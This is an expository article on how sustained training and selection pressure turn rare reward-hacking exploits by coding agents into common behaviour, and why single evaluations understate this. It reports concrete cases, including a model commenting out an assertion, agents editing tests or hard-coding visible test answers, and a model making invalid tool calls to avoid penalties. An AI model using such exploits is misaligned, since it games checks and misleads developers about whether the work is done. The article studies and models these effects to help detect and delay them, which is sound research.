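# Sustained optimisation pressure on AI agents and why single-shot evaluations understate gaming

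## What does it mean to optimise an AI agent against a score?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps using tools, such as a file editor and a command line. Optimising an agent against a score means repeatedly training it, or selecting among its outputs, to raise that score. Developers use scores because a computer can calculate one thousands of times an hour, whereas nobody can check that often whether the software works. Raising the score usually also serves its purpose, at least at first. But some ways of raising it do not, and optimisation based only on the score favours them as much as any others.

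### One bug and two ways to pass

Suppose a coding agent is given a bug report. It edits the files and submits a patch, and a script then runs unit tests, which are short programs that each run one piece of the software and check the result. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The agent can earn the 1 by fixing the bug or by making the tests pass without fixing it.

In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed logs of OpenAI's model o4-mini working on a bug that involved an assertion, a line that halts a program when a stated condition is false. The assertion failed whenever certain keys and values overlapped, and the bug report suggested removing the duplicates. Instead, o4-mini passed the tests by turning the assertion into a comment, so that it no longer ran.

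The *intended aim* is what the developers want the agent to achieve, whether or not anything measures it, which here is working software. The *proxy* is the score that training or selection raises in place of the aim, here passing tests. The *grader* is whatever assigns the score. Here it is the test script, but it can also be a reward model (a second network that predicts which outputs people prefer), a language model marking against a written rubric, or a person.

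The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models build such tasks in bulk, and the process shows where the gap between proxy and aim comes from. The developers take a repair that the maintainers of a real project have already accepted, separate it from its tests, and return the software to its broken state. Before using the task, they check that the tests fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. This check covers only those two programs, so it doesn't establish that the tests will correctly judge a third program, the one the agent submits.

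*Gaming* means raising the proxy in a way that does not serve the intended aim. Researchers call it reward hacking when the proxy is a training reward. An *exploit* is one particular way of gaming, such as commenting out the assertion. The Qwen Team list several more for coding tasks: altering the tests, writing code that handles only the inputs in the visible tests, finding the future fix in the project's version history, and fetching the original patch from the internet.

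The last case is harder to classify, because a copied patch does fix the bug. Whether it counts as gaming depends on the aim. It may be fine for someone who only wants the bug gone, but a developer who wants to train or measure debugging skill learns nothing from it. Hamin and Edelman, who introduced CAISI's review, cover both cases by defining cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its makers implemented it. This definition leaves out the agent's motives. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, explicitly says that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's.

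Graders also make mistakes when the agent isn't gaming them. An incomplete patch written in good faith may pass thin tests. Graders can also reject good solutions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off. The Qwen Team treat reward hacking as a special kind of false positive, in which the agent actively exploits a leak. In training, though, a patch that passes because the tests are thin gets the same reward of 1 as one that exploits a leak.

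An agent also does not act the same way every time. Its *policy*, the rule by which it acts, assigns probabilities to possible outputs and actions, and each *rollout*, or complete attempt at a task, is a sample from those probabilities. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 rollouts of coding agents and found that two attempts at the same task often diverge within the first few per cent of the text and then follow different strategies, even at the setting that should in theory remove randomness.

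The rate of gaming is the share of rollouts that contain an exploit. CAISI found that o4-mini had gamed the tests on 5 of 498 tasks, about 1 per cent, and found no such case for GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528. Hamin and Edelman give a rate of 0.2 per cent across all the logs, which is a lower bound because the tool that searched them could miss cases. That figure pools the logs of several models, whereas the 1 per cent is for a single *checkpoint*, a saved version of a model at one point in its training.

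### Three ways to apply pressure

*Optimisation pressure* is the amount of training, sampling or search that developers have used to raise the proxy. They apply it in three main ways.

In reinforcement learning, the training program draws a batch of rollouts from the model, a grader scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes the steps in high-scoring rollouts more probable and the steps in low-scoring ones less probable. The updated model then generates the next batch. If one rollout commented out an assertion and scored 1, the update makes that step more probable too, and the change stays in the weights when the agent moves on to other tasks.

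In *best-of-n* sampling, developers draw n outputs from an unchanged model and keep the one with the highest proxy score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) took n as far as 60,000. Selection alone can make an exploit much more likely. Suppose a bug is too hard for the agent to fix, but 1 rollout in 100 passes the tests by gaming them. With 100 draws instead of one, the chance of getting at least one exploit rises from 1 per cent to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The developers would then keep an exploit, since nothing else passes.

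The result is different for an easy bug. If half of all rollouts fix it honestly and 1 in 100 games the tests, many outputs tie at a score of 1. A random choice among them picks an exploit less than 2 per cent of the time, however large n is. The same exploit under the same pressure can therefore dominate the selected outputs on one task and stay rare on another.

In a *search loop*, a model with fixed weights proposes a solution, receives a score and builds on the best solution so far. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) uses the simplest version, on the task of speeding up small programs for graphics processors. In each round, the model proposes one change to the current best program, and the loop keeps whichever version scores better. Changes accumulate in the program, so an exploit accepted in round 5 is still there for round 6 to build on. An exploit is possible because the programs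 can read which problem configuration they are running on, although the instructions require them to work for any. To check for such exploits, the experiment sets aside a configuration as a *held-out test* and keeps its contents and results out of the optimisation.

Developers also mix these methods. The Qwen Team, for instance, drew four outputs per task, kept the best and trained the model on it.

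### From monetary policy to a boat race

The general worry is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed in British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. McIntyre (2000), in a short history of the law, reports the usual explanation that financial institutions can easily invent new kinds of assets that fall outside whatever the authorities measure. The familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and many others in machine learning quote Goodhart's law in this form.

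Goodhart's banks and Strathern's universities responded to a measure they knew about, but the agent in the best-known early case from reinforcement learning needed no such knowledge. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the course, not by progressing around it. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, reports that OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect finishing the race. The trained agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

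DeepMind (2020) later explained the episode as a side effect of reward shaping, which gives an agent points along the way so that it learns faster. Those points changed which policy was best. Circling now scored higher than racing, so further training could only have made the boat better at circling. Researchers call it *overoptimisation* when further increases in the proxy score make the agent worse at achieving the intended aim.

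### Four senses of "single-shot"

Anyone who watched the boat could see it circling, but developers mostly learn about a coding agent's gaming from evaluations. Many of these are *single-shot*, meaning they test one version of the agent once, with few attempts per task and no optimisation against the test. These four conditions are separate, so an evaluation can be single-shot in some of them and thorough in the rest.

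A test examines one saved version of a model that its developers may go on training. Cursor's coding model, Composer, is an extreme case. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes retraining it on users' reactions and releasing a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, each after a round of tests. During this training, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The team had been discarding any rollout that contained an invalid call, so the model avoided the negative reward for failing. A test of a checkpoint from before Composer learned this would not have revealed the exploit.

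Bjarnason and colleagues found that most papers on agents run each task only once. When they repeated the whole evaluation ten times, an unchanged agent's success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Chance has an even larger effect on measurements of rare behaviour. o4-mini gamed five tasks, but it could easily have been three or seven. Running each task more times solves only this problem, because an evaluator who runs every task ten times has still tested just one checkpoint.

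*Gaming Without an Attacker* applies its held-out test once, to the final program, and never returns the result to the optimisation loop, so the loop cannot have adapted to the test. This is one advantage of single-shot testing. Once developers look at a result, change the agent and run the same test again, their decisions start to carry information about the test into the agent. An uncontaminated first score is therefore little evidence of what the score will mean on the fiftieth use.

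In an ordinary evaluation, the agent has not yet been optimised against the score being measured, so the test picks up whatever habits the agent learned elsewhere. It does not show which exploits would get past the grader after thousands of scored attempts. There is a hint of this difference in CAISI's logs, where several models tried to edit the test files (o4-mini eight times) but never succeeded, because the scoring system restores those files before grading. Training against that grader would not reward these attempts, but it would continue to reward the commented-out assertion with a score of 1.

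A team optimises against a test only when it acts on the score. Running the same tests every Monday and ignoring the results does not optimise anything. In practice, teams do act on scores. Anthropic recommends starting with tasks that the agent mostly fails, to give the team "a hill to climb", and in the same guide advises making graders resistant to bypasses. Once a team uses a test to guide improvements, the test is no longer single-shot in this sense.

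### What a low rate leaves open

Let g(t) be the share of rollouts that contain an exploit after t steps of training. An evaluation at step t₀ estimates g(t₀). The claim at issue is that a low g(t₀) does not limit how high g(t) can rise later in training, and that a low exploit rate likewise sets no limit on the rate after further rounds of search or with a larger n. Adding tasks and attempts to the evaluation makes the estimate of g(t₀) more precise but gives no more information about later values. *Onset*, the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts contain an exploit, might come ten steps after the evaluation, ten thousand steps after it, or never.

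This is a weaker claim than a forecast that gaming will rise. The Qwen Team make that forecast when they call reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective", and they cite a mathematical result in support. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. It proves that, across all policies that choose actions by probability, two rewards that rank behaviour differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, which makes it useless as a score. So for practically any imperfect proxy, there is some policy that does better on the proxy than another policy but worse on the aim. The proof does not show that training will move an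 agent from one policy to the other, or how long that would take, and both are needed to call reward hacking inevitable.

The measurements so far are also mixed. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate of exploits, but increasing the budget for it had only a weakly positive effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that studies disagree on whether more capable models game more often, though capability differs from optimisation pressure on a particular score. The claim also has exceptions. On the easy bug above, best-of-n never raises the exploit rate above 2 per cent, and if a grader blocks every exploit within the agent's reach, more optimisation cannot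 increase gaming.

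## How does repeated training turn a rare exploit into the usual behaviour?

In reinforcement learning, an exploit that scores well in one batch of rollouts becomes slightly more common in the next, where it earns more reward and becomes more common still. This feedback can turn an exploit that appears in one rollout in a thousand into the usual behaviour, but it can also start so slowly that the training run ends before that happens.

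### One training step

The training program draws a group of 16 rollouts for the earlier bug, which is too hard for the agent to fix. Fifteen fail the tests and score 0, while one comments out the assertion and scores 1. A common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each rollout only with the others in its group. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, is +3.87 for the exploit and −0.26 for each failure. The update then raises or lowers the probability of each rollout's steps in proportion to its advantage.

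Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with pass-or-fail rewards the whole update points from the average failing rollout towards the average passing one, with a multiplier of √(k(G − k))/G, where G is the group size and k is the number of rollouts that passed. The formula doesn't distinguish exploits from honest fixes, so one exploit among 16 rollouts gets the same multiplier as one honest fix.

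If all 16 rollouts fail, k is 0 and so is the update. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is missing from 98 per cent of groups of 16. A variant of GRPO called DAPO discards groups in which every rollout scored the same and draws new ones. That avoids wasted updates, but if the agent cannot fix a bug, DAPO keeps only groups in which a rollout gamed the tests.

### Training has to find the exploit first

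An exploit that never appears in a rollout earns no reward, so training doesn't specifically reinforce it. Its probability may still drift, because updates to other behaviour change the same weights.

Training gets many more chances to find an exploit than an evaluation does. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs of small coding models, with more than 19.3 million rollouts in total, or about 59,000 per run. CAISI's check of o4-mini covered 498 tasks. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about six times in one of these training runs, even if it never became more common, but would have only a 5 per cent chance of appearing in 498 attempts.

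Even so, models sometimes fail to pick up an exploit during training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a deliberate attempt to induce gaming, using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to game the tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects that these models do not readily generalise hacking from one coding problem to another. Yet Deng and colleagues got smaller Qwen 3 models to game most of their rollouts. The training environments may explain the difference. Deng and colleagues used a single loophole throughout each run, so every success reinforced the same habit, whereas EleutherAI spread its problems over many kinds of exploit.

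Earlier training can also supply the first examples of an exploit. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, and at its peak it hacked in about 60 per cent of rollouts. The 7-billion-parameter version learned to hack only after fine-tuning on example transcripts had introduced the behaviour, but its rate then reached about 96 per cent.

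### The growth of an exploit with two behaviours

Suppose the agent uses the exploit with probability p and otherwise does its ordinary work. Let D be the exploit's average reward minus that of ordinary work. On the bug the agent cannot fix, D is 1.

The simplest update rule is multiplicative reweighting. Each step multiplies the probability of a behaviour by e raised to the power η times its average reward, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The rule then rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. Rescaling affects both equally and cancels out of the odds, p/(1 − p), which therefore grow by a factor of e^(ηD) at every step. Starting from a probability p₀, the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line:

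ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + ηDt

When p reaches one half, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. The number of steps to reach that point is

t = ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) / (ηD)

With ηD = 0.1, an exploit that starts at 1 in 1,000 takes about 69 steps to become the usual behaviour, and one that starts at 1 in 100,000 takes about 115. Making the exploit a hundred times rarer therefore adds only about 46 steps.

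The probability itself stays close to zero for most of that time. After 69 of the 115 steps, the rarer exploit appears in only 1 per cent of rollouts. It rises to half of rollouts in the remaining 46 steps and reaches 99 per cent after another 46. Setting the threshold for onset at a quarter of rollouts instead of half would move onset only 11 steps earlier, so the exact threshold matters little.

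In evolutionary game theory, the continuous form of the same equation is called the *replicator dynamics*. It describes how a strategy's share of a population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a training method called the natural policy gradient is equivalent to multiplicative reweighting when the policy is a softmax, the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities.

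*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of reweighting in a language model, where training makes an existing behaviour more common. The researchers fine-tuned a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions and gave no reward for the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Her refusals became more common too, and accuracy on B questions fell from 40 per cent to zero, although the questions under the two labels were identical.

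### Why rare exploits usually take longer

The formula uses the average reward of both behaviours at every step, as if training always observed the exploit, but real training has to sample the exploit before it can reinforce it. At 256 rollouts per step, the default in *SimHack*, an exploit with a probability of 1 in 1,000 first appears after about 4 steps on average. One with a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about 390 steps, so an onset at step 115 would require it to appear much earlier than average.

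Common update rules also push rare behaviours less. Under the plain softmax gradient, training moves the log-odds in proportion to how much the expected reward changes with them. That rate is Dp(1 − p), so the log-odds rise by ηDp(1 − p) per step, which is almost nothing when p is tiny. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, identified this extra factor of p as the reason why the gradient is slow to revive an action that has become improbable. Treating the steps as continuous and integrating from p₀ to one half gives

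t = [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / (ηD)

For a rare exploit the term 1/p₀ swamps the others.

GRPO lies in between. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is D√(p(1 − p)) when each behaviour has a fixed reward. The log-odds then rise by η√(p(1 − p)) per step. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a law of motion for two classes of answer that reduces to the same expression. Integrating it gives

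t = 2[√((1 − p₀)/p₀) − √(p₀/(1 − p₀))] / η

or roughly 2/(η√p₀). D has cancelled out, so if nothing else in the group varies, an exploit with a tiny edge in reward grows as fast as one with a large edge. The table applies all three rules with η = 0.1 and D = 1.

| Update rule | Rise in log-odds per step | Steps to one half from 1 in 1,000 | Steps to one half from 1 in 100,000 | Share of the wait from 1 in 1,000 spent below 1% |
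|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative reweighting | ηD | 69 | 115 | 33% |
| Group-normalised, very large groups | η√(p(1 − p)) | about 630 | about 6,300 | 69% |
| Plain softmax gradient | ηDp(1 − p) | about 10,100 | about 1,000,000 | 89% |

In the table, making the exploit a hundred times rarer multiplies the wait by 1.7 under multiplicative reweighting, by 10 with normalisation and by about 100 under the plain gradient. The table does not show that one method is safer than another, because developers tune η separately for each.

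The square-root result also requires groups large enough to contain the exploit regularly. When the group size G is much smaller than 1/p, Bay and Yearick's exact sum gives an average rise of about ηp√(G − 1), which is again proportional to p. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves that normalisation multiplies the plain gradient by at most √(G − 1). That limit is 3.9 for groups of 16, so an exploit at 1 in 1,000 needs at least 2,600 steps in this model instead of 630. At the group sizes developers commonly use, the wait for very rare exploits therefore grows as 1/p₀ again.

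Some developers also subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point, measured by the *KL divergence* between the two. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy under the combined score shifts the exploit's log-odds by D/β. With D = 1 and β = 0.1, that is a shift of 10. This is enough for an exploit that starts at 1 in 1,000 to reach one half, which takes a shift of 6.9, but not for one that starts at 1 in 100,000, which takes 11.5. Deng and colleagues used a default weight of 0.001, which is far too weak to stop either exploit from becoming that common.

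The two-behaviour model also leaves out the fact that an agent has to work out how a real exploit is done. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against tests with three known loopholes. They counted hacking as sustained once it reached 25 per cent in two consecutive checks, which happened near step 164. From a later checkpoint, they switched to complete tests for 80 steps, and hacking fell to 3 per cent. When they brought the faulty tests back, hacking returned to 25 per cent in 22 steps.

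That return corresponds to a rise in log-odds of about 0.11 per step. If the exploit had grown at that rate from the beginning, it would have started at about 1 in 150 million, far too rare for training to have sampled it, so early growth must have been much slower. Beigi and colleagues found that before hacking rose sharply, the model became able to judge whether a solution was correct, then to predict what the tests would accept, and only near step 103 to explain how to exploit the difference. Even among checkpoints that all hacked in under 5 per cent of rollouts, these abilities distinguished later behaviour. Twenty steps on, checkpoints that had rarely shown them when questioned hacked in 5 per cent of rollouts, compared with 37 per cent for those that had often shown them.

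### When honest work earns the same reward

An exploit becomes more common by displacing behaviour that scores lower. If an honest fix also scores 1, multiplicative reweighting leaves the ratio between the two unchanged while both displace the failures. On the easy bug, where half of all rollouts fix the problem and 1 in 100 games the tests, training in this model would end with about 2 per cent exploits, similar to the share under best-of-n.

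Under the plain gradient, the rare exploit does even worse. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that when several behaviours share the highest reward, the one that starts out more common pulls further ahead. A behaviour with a slightly lower reward can also delay learning of the best one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. When the best action starts at 5 per cent and a lower-reward action at 1 per cent, 100 iterations bring the policy close to the optimum. When the two starting values are swapped, the policy first moves towards the lower-reward action and takes more than 7,000 iterations to escape.

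Language models complicate this because one set of weights produces both the fixes and the exploits. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, showed that an update that favours correct answers can favour exploits even more. In their simulations, the outcome depended on the initial share of exploits among accepted answers. When that share was 10 per cent, correctness improved throughout training. At 30 per cent, it rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent, it fell from the beginning.

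They also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture in which 30 per cent of the answers were correct and 30 per cent copied the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. Copying probably became the usual behaviour because the same trick works on every prompt, whereas a correct answer requires applying the rules each time.

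For a given exploit, D therefore shrinks as the agent gets better at honest work and grows when the tasks become too hard.

### Does the starting rate predict onset?

Jessica Li tested the effect of p₀ directly in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). Li had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. Only the rewarded word changed between runs. The last column of the table below gives the average rise in log-odds that each result implies.

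| Rewarded word | Starting rate | Steps to one half | Rise in log-odds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |

Rarer words took longer, as they do under all three rules. The two most common words grew at nearly the same rate per step, which fits multiplicative reweighting, but words below 1 per cent grew more slowly than they would under that rule. Prime Intellect attributes the delay to an early search phase and concludes that there is "no safe rarity threshold".

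The data are too limited to support that conclusion. Every starting rate in the table is a multiple of 1/640, which suggests that the figure for "Tuesday" comes from a single appearance in 640 stories. If the batch size of 128 refers to stories, the word would have appeared about once every five steps at the start of training. The experiment shows that training can amplify an exploit that appears that often, but it did not test one that appears once in a thousand steps.

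In other experiments, Li kept the rewarded word the same ("silver") and changed the visible task. It took 38 steps for the word to appear in half of the responses when the model had to pass every check to earn the visible reward, which it almost never did. It took 58 steps when the model got partial credit for each check, and 77 when only seven checks were active. While the model could still improve at the visible task, that task accounted for much of the difference in reward between responses, and the hidden word accounted for less of it.

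Deng and colleagues found that the starting rate was a poor guide to when onset would occur across different models and training recipes. Some policies with a higher initial hacking rate reached onset later than policies with a lower one. The two-behaviour formula shows how this can happen. An exploit that starts at 1 per cent with ηD = 0.05 needs 92 steps to reach 50 per cent, while one that starts at 0.1 per cent with ηD = 0.1 needs 69.

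The two studies are compatible because Li compared words under a fixed training recipe, and Li's results with "silver" show that onset shifts when the task changes. The starting rate helps to rank exploits within one recipe, but it cannot rank recipes that differ in learning rate or in how well honest work scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that onset differs substantially between kinds of exploit, depending on how closely the exploit is entangled with the task.

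### Simulating a training run in advance

Deng and colleagues built their data from LeetCode programming problems, two Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and 33 recipes. They used two environments and planted one loophole in each. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a test function called run_tests() without showing it, and the model could earn full reward by writing its own version. In the other 20 runs, the model could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to examples shown in the prompt.

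The team could shift onset from the same starting policy by changing the training recipe. Drawing more rollouts per problem made onset earlier, presumably because training then found the exploit sooner. The learning rate and the order of the problems also mattered. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier onset than many other orders. The researchers suggest that this leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few honest solutions compete with an exploit.

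Their simulator, SimHack, tracks the probabilities that a rollout on each training problem is correct, a hack, or neither. At each simulated step, it uses these probabilities to sample outcomes for the problems the recipe schedules. It then updates the probabilities, including those for problems outside the batch, because a hack that earns reward on one problem can make hacking more likely on another. The team estimates how strong these effects are from real runs. For a new recipe, SimHack needs only rollouts from the untrained policy to set the starting probabilities. Repeated simulations then give a range of onset times for hacking.

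In the main test, the team fitted SimHack to 10 runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the median onset for eight recipes on the larger model. The average error was 11.3 per cent, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 means a perfect ordering. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others gave an error of 23.5 per cent and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies so much between repeated runs.

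Both methods have an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, which uses a lower learning rate. The team assigns the last training step to runs that never reach onset, so this recipe probably never reached it in reality or in simulation. Without this recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9 per cent, still about half that of the real runs.

The researchers then used the simulator to choose among hand-designed problem orders, and trained the larger model on the four that looked best. The onset of hacking came 96.6 per cent later on average than with four ordinary orders, and accuracy without hacking, measured before onset, was 4.7 per cent higher in relative terms. One of the ordinary orders deliberately put the most hack-prone problems first, which makes the new orders look somewhat better by comparison. The new orders only delayed hacking, so it could still appear in a longer run.

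SimHack has so far predicted onset only for two planted loopholes in small models, and every target recipe drew on the same pool of problems as the runs SimHack learned from. It also works only if someone can label the hacks. Deng and colleagues could do so because they had complete tests that the exploits failed and knew which loophole to look for. If an exploit passed all those tests and nobody knew to look for it, the simulator would learn to count it as a correct solution.

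## What happens to the intended aim as the optimised score keeps rising?

When developers optimise an imperfect proxy, performance on the intended aim usually improves at first. With more optimisation the gains shrink, and they sometimes turn into losses. Whether and how soon losses appear depends mostly on the kind of errors in the proxy.

### How far the policy has moved

To plot the aim against optimisation pressure, researchers need a unit of pressure. The usual choice is the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. If Q(x) is the probability of output x before optimisation and P(x) its probability afterwards, then

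KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence of the optimised policy from the original is the average, over the outputs the optimised policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. It is zero if nothing has changed. If a policy stops producing half of its outputs and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

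Best-of-n leaves the model alone, but the selected outputs still follow a new distribution. An output that scores higher than a share u of all outputs becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, because any of the n draws could be the winner and the other n − 1 must all score lower. If no two outputs tie, averaging the logarithm gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

That is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 10.00 for n = 60,000. Going from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 takes 60 times as many samples but adds only about 4 nats.

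### A reward model in place of people

Measuring the intended aim at every level of optimisation pressure would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

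The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's score set to zero, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

The coefficients a and b are positive and differ between methods and proxies. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right when d is very small.

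Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score declined less under optimisation pressure. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. An optimised model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The team compared only those two sizes.

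The curves are averages, and results for single questions are much less regular. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The top-scoring answer out of 10 was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 it was a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000 it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model is evidently an imperfect proxy too, and the experiment does not measure how far its scores differ from what people want.

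### Where the curves turn

The best-of-n curve has slope a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). The score returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·ln d. The gold score peaks at b·e^(a/b − 1), when d = e^(a/b − 1), and returns to its starting value about 2.7 times as far out. Because a/b is in the exponent, a small error in estimating it moves the peak a long way. If a/b is 3.6 instead of 4, the best-of-n peak is 10 per cent closer, but the reinforcement learning peak is 33 per cent closer.

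The table shows three best-of-n curves with invented coefficients.

| n | KL (nats) | Gold score, a = 0.8, b = 0 | Gold score, a = 1, b = 0.25 | Gold score, a = 1.2, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.94 | 0.95 | −0.04 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 2.53 | 0.66 | −1.21 |

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks near n = 147. It is almost the same at n = 4, where it is still rising, as at n = 60,000, where it is falling.

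A test at n = 4 alone would show a healthy gain of 0.64 but couldn't distinguish the three curves, which all pass through that point. By n = 60,000, they range from 2.53 to −1.21. A developer who assumed that gains grow in proportion to d would expect 2.53, whichever curve was the real one. A second test at n = 16 would already distinguish the three, and if the formula holds, two accurate measurements are enough to calculate both coefficients.

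### Penalties and early stopping

Developers use a KL penalty to keep the policy where the reward model is still accurate. Gao and colleagues varied the size of this penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A larger penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, much as early stopping would, but the gold score there was no better than that of an unpenalised run at the same distance. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

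The proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks, so it can't show when to stop training. An alternative is to fit a new reward model several times during training, using fresh comparisons each time. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, dividing a run into k equal rounds raises the final gold score by b·d·ln k. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their formula but did not test it.

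KL divergence is also a poor common scale for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning used far more of it, both to reach the peak gold score and to pass it. A policy can change in ways that affect neither the gold nor the proxy score, which increases the divergence without adding useful optimisation pressure. A small, well-aimed change can add a lot of pressure with little divergence. The two methods looked much more alike in a plot of gold scores against proxy scores, where reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A best-of-n test at 6 nats is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a training run that has moved by 6 nats.

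### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation breaks the link between proxy and goal. These four often occur together.

The regressional kind comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height goes with ability only loosely, so the tallest candidates will on average play less well than their height suggests. If the proxy is the true value X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected true value of an output with proxy score u is

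E[X | proxy = u] = u · Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the true value and the noise have equal variances, an output that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. Noise of this kind makes the proxy overstate the gains, and the overstatement grows as selection gets stronger. But the ratio of variances is always positive, so the expected true value still rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues concluded that their falling curves must have another cause, or that the noise in their proxies breaks the formula's assumptions.

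They mainly suspect the extremal kind, in which optimisation pushes outputs into a range where the score no longer tracks the aim as it did before. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They attribute most of the b term to this effect, though they inferred this from the shape of the curves and did not isolate the effect in an experiment. Extremal effects are hard to foresee because tests on ordinary outputs never reach the range where the relationship fails.

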